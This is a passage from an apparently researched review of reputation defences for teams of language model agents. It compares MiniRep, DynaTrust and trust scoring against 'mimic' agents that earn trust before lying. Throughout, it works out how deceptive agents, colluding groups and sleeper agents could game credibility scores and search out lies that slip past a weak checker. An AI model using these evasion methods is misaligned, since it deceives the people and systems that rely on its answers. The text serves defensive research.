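where c is its credibility, which starts at 1. Confidence is how strongly the agent holds its current view.

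Credibility depends on a public signal S for each option. In each round, the system computes

new S = 0.6 × old S + 0.4 × (change in the option's share × average credibility of its supporters − penalty)

new c = old c + 0.1 × (new S − old S) × e^(−0.5 × share).

The last factor rewards agents for backing an option before its support rises. The penalty applies to surges of support from agents with low credibility.

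In the simulation, 100 language model agents chose between quantum physics, which He and colleagues arbitrarily made the true option, and neuromorphic physics. Seventy agents began on the false side. Of the 30 who began on the true side, ten were very hard to persuade. The results are averages over ten trials of 30 rounds each. The comparison systems weighted agents by money staked, gave everyone an equal vote with visible popularity, or let agents judge the evidence without a social signal.

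Credibility Governance moved the group steadily towards the true option, while the staking and popularity systems drifted away from it. It also recovered best after a burst of misinformation. The experiment's set-up helped it, because the true option naturally progressed faster and had ten stubborn agents on its side, while the false option had none.

He and colleagues then added attackers that tried, in several ways, to create artificial shifts in support, and varied the number of attackers and the amount of noise in the evidence. Credibility Governance lost less accuracy than the staking and popularity systems, and it withstood a larger share of attackers before it collapsed. He and colleagues did not test bribery, collusion arranged outside the platform, or mimicry.

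The lack of a mimicry test matters because the credibility update doesn't depend on which option is correct. S measures how fast an option's support is growing, and an agent earns credit for backing an option whose S is rising. Suppose support for option A climbs from 30 to 50 per cent in two rounds and then stays there. Everyone's credibility is close to 1, so the penalty is negligible. The next table compares an agent that backs A throughout with a mimic that moves to option B as soon as the growth stops.

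| Round | Support for A | Signal for A | Loyal supporter's credibility | Mimic's credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 0 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.040 | 1.0033 | 1.0033 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.064 | 1.0051 | 1.0051 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.038 | 1.0032 | 1.0071 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.023 | 1.0020 | 1.0083 |

The loyal supporter loses most of its gain once A stops growing, even if A is true. The mimic keeps earning credit on the false side, because B's signal rises back towards zero after being negative while B lost support. To build credibility, a mimic needs to predict what the crowd will do next, but it doesn't need to know any physics.

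A coordinated group can earn credit without predicting how support will move. If ten of 100 equally weighted agents switch sides together every round, they move support by ten percentage points each time and receive credit for the movement they cause.

Such a group would gain weight slowly at the published settings. Because weight grows with e^(2c), an agent doubles its weight when c rises by ln(2)/2, or 0.35. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rises in S that the agent catches must add up to at least 3.5. The ten switching agents would need about 90 rounds to double their weight. By the end of a 30-round run, it would have grown by about a quarter. Even if the entire crowd changed sides every round and the mimic always moved with it, doubling would take 12 rounds.

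One reason not to rely on these figures is that He et al. list a switching penalty of 0.3 among their settings, but the printed formulas don't include it. A deduction close to that size would remove any gain from the switching strategy, but it would also penalize honest agents who change their minds when the evidence changes.

The second reason is that the printed formulas seem too weak to produce the published results. If support for the true option rose evenly from 30 to 100 per cent over 30 rounds, an agent who backed it from the start would gain less than 1 per cent in weight. Yet He and colleagues report that switching off the credibility updates sharply reduced the group's progress towards the truth. Their code may scale the signal differently. If the code lets honest agents gain substantial weight within 30 rounds, a mimic that judges the group's opinion well can gain weight at least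 as fast.

Rewarding agents for the measured progress of the option they back might solve the problem, but when He and colleagues tried it, the group converged much less reliably because short-term progress was noisy. Movement in opinion was the better guide in their simulation, where most agents were sincere, but it is a poor guide if attackers cause much of the movement.

### Three proposed defences

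He and colleagues suggest three ways to resist mimicry and collusion but did not test any of them against a mimic.

One defence is to make credibility harder to gain suddenly, through slower updates, caps or decay, and to lightly audit influential agents and bursts of support. The TrustGuard simulations provide some evidence for slower scores, but they involved file-sharing nodes with fixed patterns of behaviour. Slower updates also let a mimic keep its credibility for longer once it starts to misbehave.

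A cap on credibility gains would limit an agent's influence more directly. If c could never rise more than 0.35 above its starting value, no agent's weight could more than double at the same level of confidence. But this would also weaken the mechanism's main benefit. At equal confidence, 30 agents can outvote 70 others of unchanged credibility only if each has more than 2.33 times the weight of each opponent, which takes a credibility gain of 0.42. Under the cap, the well-informed minority in the simulation could not win through credibility alone and would have to persuade some of the majority. Audits avoid this trade-off if someone can check whether an influential agent's claims are true.

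Another proposal is to require several signals to agree before an agent gains much influence. He and colleagues suggest prediction accuracy, peer assessments and long-term behaviour. The closest evidence comes from *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, which simulates a network where researchers publish and rate papers without a central journal. It proposes ranking each account by its weakest signal, so an attacker gains nothing by inflating one signal while another stays low. Under this rule, networks of fake identities, collusion rings and floods of generated papers all lost rank once the attacks went beyond a small scale.

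That protection made the ranking of honest researchers less accurate. The correlation between an honest account's rank and its true quality was 0.51 under the weakest-signal rule and 0.62 under a plain average of the signals. When recognition by other researchers was a poorer guide to quality, the correlations fell to 0.31 and 0.49. About 5 per cent of honest accounts lost at least ten percentile points of rank because they looked suspicious on one of the checks for manipulation. In a more varied population, this happened to 9.5 per cent of researchers with unusual but legitimate habits, such as reading very fast or publishing in bursts, and to 3.5 per cent of the rest.

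These results have little bearing on mimicry. The simulated attacks inflated some signals without the good work that would normally raise all of them, whereas a mimic in its build phase does that work. Its predictions are accurate, its peers rate it highly and its long-term behaviour is sound, so the signals agree. The paper predicts that an attacker who oscillates between good and bad behaviour would raise one signal and lower another. However, the simulations tested only three of the paper's nine predictions about different attacks, and oscillation was not among them. A larger simulation with evolving attackers has been specified but not yet run.

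The weakest-signal rule could still limit the damage a mimic does once it starts lying, if some of the signals react quickly. Suppose a system keeps three exponential averages of an agent's results, with forgetting factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, and all three stand at 0.95. One lie lowers them to 0.57, 0.86 and 0.94. The rule would then score the agent at 0.57, whereas taking the mean of the three would give 0.79. After a long run of lies, the score would recover only as fast as the slowest average. However, an honest agent with the same record would also drop to 0.57 after a single mistake.

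The remaining proposal is to look for signs of manipulation, such as sudden bursts of support, agents that always back one another, and suspicious links between accounts. Credibility Governance already does a simple version of this by penalizing surges of support from agents with low credibility. Without this penalty, the group was more prone to follow false surges and was less accurate. But the penalty is proportional to 1 minus the supporters' average credibility, so it shrinks as mimics gain credibility. As printed, the penalty becomes a bonus once that average exceeds 1, unless the code prevents this.

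Detectors of this kind are better suited to catching crowds of fake accounts than a lone mimic with a long and varied record, who produces no burst and has no accomplices. The checks in the publishing simulations have another weakness. They compare accounts with one another and flag roughly the same proportion however many attackers there are, so the number of false alarms is predictable, but the checks don't become stricter when an attack grows.

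### Trust without a score

A mimic can also win agents' trust in a team that keeps no scores. Zhang and colleagues cite *Data poisoning in LLM multiagent societies* (Park, Lim and colleagues, *ETRI Journal*, 2026) as evidence that agents can build trust among their peers and later supply fabricated information. The paper studies a financial discussion, and its subtitle attributes the failed decisions to social proof, the tendency to treat other people's agreement as evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that the work does not explicitly target agent reputation. It therefore supports the idea that language model agents can be deceived by a build phase, but it doesn't show how any scoring rule would respond.

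This kind of trust can let mimics win even when every vote counts equally. In a team of ten, three mimics would lose seven to three if nobody changed their mind, but they would win six to four if they persuaded three honest agents during the discussion.

A credibility-weighted vote may also come too late to repair such damage. In a test on 50 programming problems, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a single Llama agent solved 32 per cent before talking to its team and 16 per cent afterwards. With credibility scores, the team solved 16 per cent in the chain layout and 12 per cent in the random layout. They attribute the poor results mainly to a judge that could not assess code reliably, but the single agent's accuracy had already halved before the scores had any effect.

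## Which defences for teams of language model agents have been tested?

Three defences have been tested against agents that behave well before they attack. Zhang and colleagues built MiniRep, which checks each answer before counting it. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks the instructions that agents send one another. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* instead tests trust weights based only on earlier answers, as in the basic loop. None of these tests included a mimic that lies once, when the most is at stake, and then returns to honest work.

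### How MiniRep checks an answer before counting it

MiniRep combines several agents' answers to the same question without being given the correct one. It estimates the quality of each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Three-quarters of the estimate normally comes from a checker, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained to recognise correct answers. The rest depends on how well the answer agrees with the others. Another small model checks for signs of manipulation, such as text telling other agents to ignore their instructions. MiniRep can flag an answer when both models rate it as suspicious.

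It then adjusts the weight that each agent has earned from its record:

adjusted weight = historical weight × e^(3(q − m) − 8r)

Here q is the quality of the agent's answer, m is the median quality of all the answers, and r is a risk score. If MiniRep flags the answer, r is at least 0.9 and the weight shrinks by a further factor of 100, so the agent has almost no weight even if its record is excellent.

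An unflagged lie is harder to contain, because an agent's weight rises steeply with its past scores. Under the formulas as printed, an agent whose answers scored 0.95 over 30 questions gets about 34 times the weight of one whose answers scored 0.6. Three mimics with the higher score would outweigh seven honest agents with the lower one by 102 to 7. If the checker rated the mimics' lie 0.5 below the median but nothing else counted against it, they would still outweigh the honest agents by 23 to 7.

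MiniRep also caps the combined weight of agents built on the same model, so three equally weighted agents that share a model count as 1.11 agents. The cap addresses a problem described in *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems: agents with a common model or common sources can make the same mistakes, so their agreement may overstate the evidence. But the cap also reduces the weight of honest agents that share a model. If the three mimics shared one model and the seven honest agents were spread over three models, the mimics would still outweigh them, 8.4 to 3.2.

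After choosing an answer, MiniRep updates the records. Its measure of recent quality moves 30 per cent of the way towards a worse result but only 8 per cent of the way towards a better one, a form of slow gain and fast loss. A flagged agent has very little influence for the next three questions. After that, ten good answers are enough to reduce the main record of suspicion to about 7 per cent of its starting value.

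### What the MiniRep tests found

Zhang and colleagues used ten agents, three of them malicious, and 100 tasks from each of three datasets: competition maths (MATH), programming (HumanEval Pro) and labelling the emotions in short texts (GoEmotions). They varied the mix of strong and weak models, the choice of malicious agents and the attack, which gave 112 conditions per dataset. Only two of the seven attacks had a build phase.

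The table gives average scores in per cent, first without an attack and then under attack. This version of EigenTrust weights agents by how far their good ratings exceed their bad ones.

| Task | Equal votes | Beta score | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.25 → 43.75 | 55.25 → 54.37 | 56.00 → 42.01 | 66.75 → 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50 → 51.75 | 76.75 → 73.87 | 76.50 → 77.92 | 77.75 → 78.15 |
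| GoEmotions, all labels right | 18.50 → 10.71 | 21.50 → 19.59 | 17.75 → 12.42 | 21.75 → 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 → 27.89 | 35.89 → 34.87 | 35.32 → 28.53 | 34.42 → 33.94 |

MiniRep's clearest lead was on MATH, where it scored 61.95 per cent under attack, compared with 54.37 for the Beta score, the best of seven rival methods. Most of that lead seems to come from picking better answers on MATH in general, not from resisting attackers, because MiniRep was already 11.5 points ahead of the Beta score without an attack. Under attack, MiniRep lost 4.80 points and the Beta score lost only 0.88, so the gap narrowed.

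The two attacks with a build phase are closer to mimicry. Zhang and colleagues report separate results for each on HumanEval Pro, with seven agents built on strong models and three on weak ones. In the on-off attack, the malicious agents were honest for 30 tasks and lied on the other 70. In the adaptive attack, they were also honest for the first 30 tasks, but then only some of them lied at a time. The published rates imply that they attacked on 31 to 49 of the remaining 70 tasks.

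| Malicious agents | On-off: equal votes | On-off: best rival | On-off: MiniRep | Adaptive: equal votes | Adaptive: best rival | Adaptive: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From stronger models | 45 | 78 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Random choice 1 | 46 | 81 | 82 | 78 | 82 | 79 |
| Random choice 2 | 45 | 79 | 82 | 80 | 80 | 83 |
| From weaker models | 48 | 80 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

MiniRep beat the best rival in five of the eight conditions, tied in two and lost in one. It won by 1 to 3 tasks (one point each), which is weak evidence of better protection. Without an attack, MiniRep solved 79 tasks with this team, and it solved more than that in seven of the eight conditions with an attack.

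The drop under equal voting is much larger, from 83 tasks solved without an attack to between 45 and 48 under the on-off attack. This is probably because the vote on code favours programs with identical structure, so three copies of one wrong program can beat seven right programs that are all written differently. Any method that reduces the attackers' weight helps, and even the plain Beta score kept the team at 75 to 80 tasks.

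The on-off attack also gave MiniRep many chances to catch each liar. MiniRep flagged only 9 per cent of attack answers on the programming tasks, across the five types of attack used to train its screening models. If each lie independently had that chance of being flagged, an agent would have about a 60 per cent chance of being flagged within ten lies. A mimic that lied only once would escape the flag 91 per cent of the time, and only a low quality rating could then stop it.

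Other features of the tests limit what they can show about a real team:

- The agents never read one another's answers, so no mimic could persuade an honest agent to change its mind.
- The system knew which agents shared a model, and no agent could change its identity.
- MiniRep could flag at most three parseable answers out of ten, which matched the number of attackers.
- There were no significance tests, and the 112 conditions reused the same 100 tasks.

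The screening models were also trained on examples of both build-phase attacks. However, MiniRep did about as well against two attacks that made small changes to honest answers and were left out of that training. It scored 61.00 and 62.38 per cent against them on MATH.

### Do older reputation methods fail on language model agents?

Zhang and colleagues argue that classical results about reputation do not transfer to debates between agents. One of their reasons is that a debate produces a single combined answer, so nobody observes what each agent contributed. This is a problem when agents persuade one another, which is why Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate each agent's contribution. But the MiniRep tests did not have this problem, because the system recorded every agent's answer separately and gave each older method a quality score for every agent.

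Their other reason is that an attack on a debate can produce an answer that looks reasonable but is wrong, so the outcome doesn't expose the liar. This lack of outcome feedback would affect any reputation system whose operator never learns the truth.

The results suggest that poor feedback harms the older methods more than their age does. All the rivals that kept a record learned from the same small checker, not from the right answers. On MATH, the checker gave low ratings to about 45 per cent of the answers that contained no attack. EigenTrust uses equal weights if no agent has more good evidence than bad, which probably explains why it did no better than equal voting there. On HumanEval Pro, where the checker gave low ratings to only 6 per cent of such answers, EigenTrust came within a quarter of a point of MiniRep. A fairer test of the claim would give the older methods the right answers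 after each task.

### DynaTrust and agents with a trigger

Li and colleagues study sleeper agents that turn malicious when a request contains a particular pattern. Their defence, DynaTrust, checks the instructions that agents send one another. A small language model lets clearly harmless instructions through and refers the rest to a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score multiplied by its stated confidence.

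The verdict then updates the sender's trust, α/(α + β), a form of the Beta score. An unsafe instruction adds much more to β than a safe one adds to α. If trust falls below 0.3, the system disconnects the agent and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but a clean memory.

The tests used five language models and four frameworks for building agent teams. They included five ordinary programming tasks for every task drawn from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The next table gives averages. In it, "zero trust" means that the system isolates an agent after one failed check.

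| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Zero trust | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence, blocked 48.7 per cent of attacks. DynaTrust blocked nearly as many attacks as zero trust without disrupting ordinary work, which is a good reason not to expel agents for one mistake.

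Most of the protection came from checking the current instruction. When Li and colleagues removed the changing trust scores, the system still blocked about 80 per cent of attacks, averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model. Adding the scores raised this to 92 per cent and cut the share of tasks wrongly flagged from about 7 to 2 per cent.

The trust formula also tolerates more attacks from an agent with a longer build phase. Suppose an agent starts with α at 1 and β at 0, and an unsafe act counts ten times as much as a safe one. The system disconnects the agent at its eighth detected attack if it has built up 30 safe acts, but only at its 71st if it has built up 300. In a published example with 20 attacks spread over 100 interactions, the system disconnected the agent only at interaction 69. The jury can still block individual attacks before disconnection, but a mimic might also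 sit on juries with a strong vote until its trust collapses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could bypass the checks by dominating the experts in one field.

The tests don't show how DynaTrust would handle a plausible wrong answer. It checks for harmful intent, and the test attacks were patterned on openly harmful requests. A mimic that recommended the wrong supplier, or left a subtle error in a calculation, might never look dangerous to the jury. The sleeper agents also turned malicious when a trigger appeared, not when their trust was highest.

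### Why frozen trust suits a mimic

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested a mimic that deliberately earned trust. In its experiments, one attacker tried to persuade a small team of agents to accept a wrong answer over ten rounds of discussion. The questions required common sense or asked which software tool to use.

The defence began with ten warm-up questions whose answers the system's owner knew. Each agent's trust score was the square of its accuracy, so 80 per cent accuracy gave 0.64. The system attached these scores to the agents' messages, told readers to treat them as the main factor in their decision, and then froze the scores.

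When trust is frozen after a warm-up, an attacker can be honest for ten questions and then lie for as long as the system runs, because no lie can lower its weight. The mimic in the test knew which questions belonged to the warm-up and answered those correctly.

A second version of the defence kept updating trust after the warm-up, using a random 20 per cent of the questions, for which the owner also had to know the right answers. The table shows how often honest agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one, counting only questions on which the whole honest team succeeded without an attacker.

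| Model | No trust scores | Frozen trust, ordinary attacker | Frozen trust, mimic | Updated trust, mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

Frozen trust scores worked well against an attacker that lied from the start, but they became the greatest advantage of a mimic, which earned trust before lying. Updating the scores undid most of the harm, but the average result was still the same as with no trust scores. Two models did better with updated scores than with none, and three did worse.

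GPT-OSS 120B was the hardest model to mislead without trust scores and the easiest with frozen ones. Adding up the scores doesn't explain this, because five honest agents with trust of 0.64 each would total 3.2, against a mimic's 1. Agents could hear only one neighbour in some layouts, but the mimic's success rate averaged 95 per cent over three layouts, so it must have been at least 85 per cent even when every agent could hear all the others. The agents may have followed the most trusted speaker instead of adding up the scores. If agents respond only to the ranking of the scores, capping them would offer little protection.

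When all agents started with equal trust, updates alone held an ordinary attacker to 12 per cent on average. The experiments did not test that version against a mimic. They also did not test a gap in the scoring rule, which grades only each agent's first answer, before the discussion starts. A mimic could answer correctly, earn credit, and then argue for the wrong answer. Grading what agents say during the discussion would close this gap.

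### How the tested defences compare

Two other designs address malicious agents but not the phase in which an agent builds credibility. In *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to score messages in a debate. In each round, protected agents blacklist the lowest-scoring speakers. The blacklist starts empty in every debate, so a mimic gains nothing from good behaviour in earlier debates, but the system also keeps no record of earlier lies. Detection accuracy ranged from 85.9 to 92.1 per cent across six datasets, against agents assigned to be malicious. Feng and Pan discuss attackers that imitate good answers or introduce distortions gradually, but did not test them.

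*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has agents rate one another's work and gives more weight to raters with better reputations. This creates an opening for a camouflage attack, although the most trusted rater counts for at most 2.7 times as much as the least trusted if reputations stay between 0 and 1. The penalty, as printed, is proportional to the score an agent receives for its work, so an agent that scores zero loses no reputation. Lou and colleagues describe the opposite effect, which suggests a mistake in the formula.

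The table compares the defences tested against agents whose behaviour changed. Their results use different measures, so the percentages can't be ranked.

| Defence | Signal used | Needs the right answers while running? | Attacker tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniRep (Zhang and colleagues) | Current answer, agreement and record | No | Honest for 30 tasks, then lies on all or some of 70 | 79–83% of programming tasks solved; best rivals 78–82% |
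| DynaTrust (Li and colleagues) | Current instruction and record | No | Normal until triggered | 92.4% of attacks blocked |
| Frozen trust (*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*) | Ten warm-up answers | Yes, for the warm-up | Honest in the warm-up, then lies | 73% of honest agents misled |
| Updated trust (*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*) | Warm-up and later answers | Yes, for the warm-up and 20% of later questions | Honest in the warm-up, then lies | 22% of honest agents misled |

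These tests are unusual because they let the threat change. Yang and colleagues observe that many evaluations fix the attacker's position and powers for the whole run, while real systems may add agents, reroute messages and change who trusts whom. They also warn that a claim to withstand a given share of malicious agents means little unless the system controls who can join, since an attacker could otherwise add more.

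### When the checker is weaker than the agent

Checking the current answer is the only one of these methods that can stop a mimic's first lie. But the checker is often much weaker than the agents it checks, as in MiniRep. A weak checker can still help, because recognising a wrong answer may be easier than finding the right one. Its judgment can also be combined with the agents' votes, and if the vote is close, a modest reduction in the liars' weight may be enough to change the result.

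How much it helps depends on the task. In the MiniRep tests, the checker gave low ratings to these shares of answers under the five attacks it was trained on.

| Task | Attack answers rated low | Other answers rated low |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 98% | 45% |
| HumanEval Pro | 31% | 6% |
| GoEmotions | 91% | 60% |

The other answers include honest mistakes, so some of their low ratings were correct. On MATH, a low rating only about doubles the odds that an answer is an attack, but a good rating divides them by more than 30. The checker can therefore identify answers that are probably safe, but not which of the rest are lies. On programming tasks, 69 per cent of attack answers avoided a low rating. A mimic with enough weight to win the vote would usually get its first lie past this check.

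The checker's judgement also depends partly on the agents, because its input includes how many of them gave each answer. This helps when most agents are honest and right, but it can count against an expert who is the only one to get a hard question right. And if mimics persuade honest agents during a discussion, the resulting agreement becomes evidence in the mimics' favour.

DynaTrust instead has stronger agents examine an instruction when its small model is uncertain about it, so the small model only has to flag instructions that need a closer look. This suits a weak checker better than making the final decision, but the stronger agents never see a lie that the small model classifies as harmless with high confidence.

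A capable mimic could also search for a lie that the checker accepts. Suppose the checker catches 98 per cent of lies and the mimic can practise on a copy of it. If the checker's mistakes were independent, the mimic would have an 18 per cent chance of finding a lie that passes among ten candidates and an 87 per cent chance among a hundred. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers with such access to the screening models. Keeping the checker secret would make the search harder, but a mimic could still learn over time from which of its answers the system accepts.
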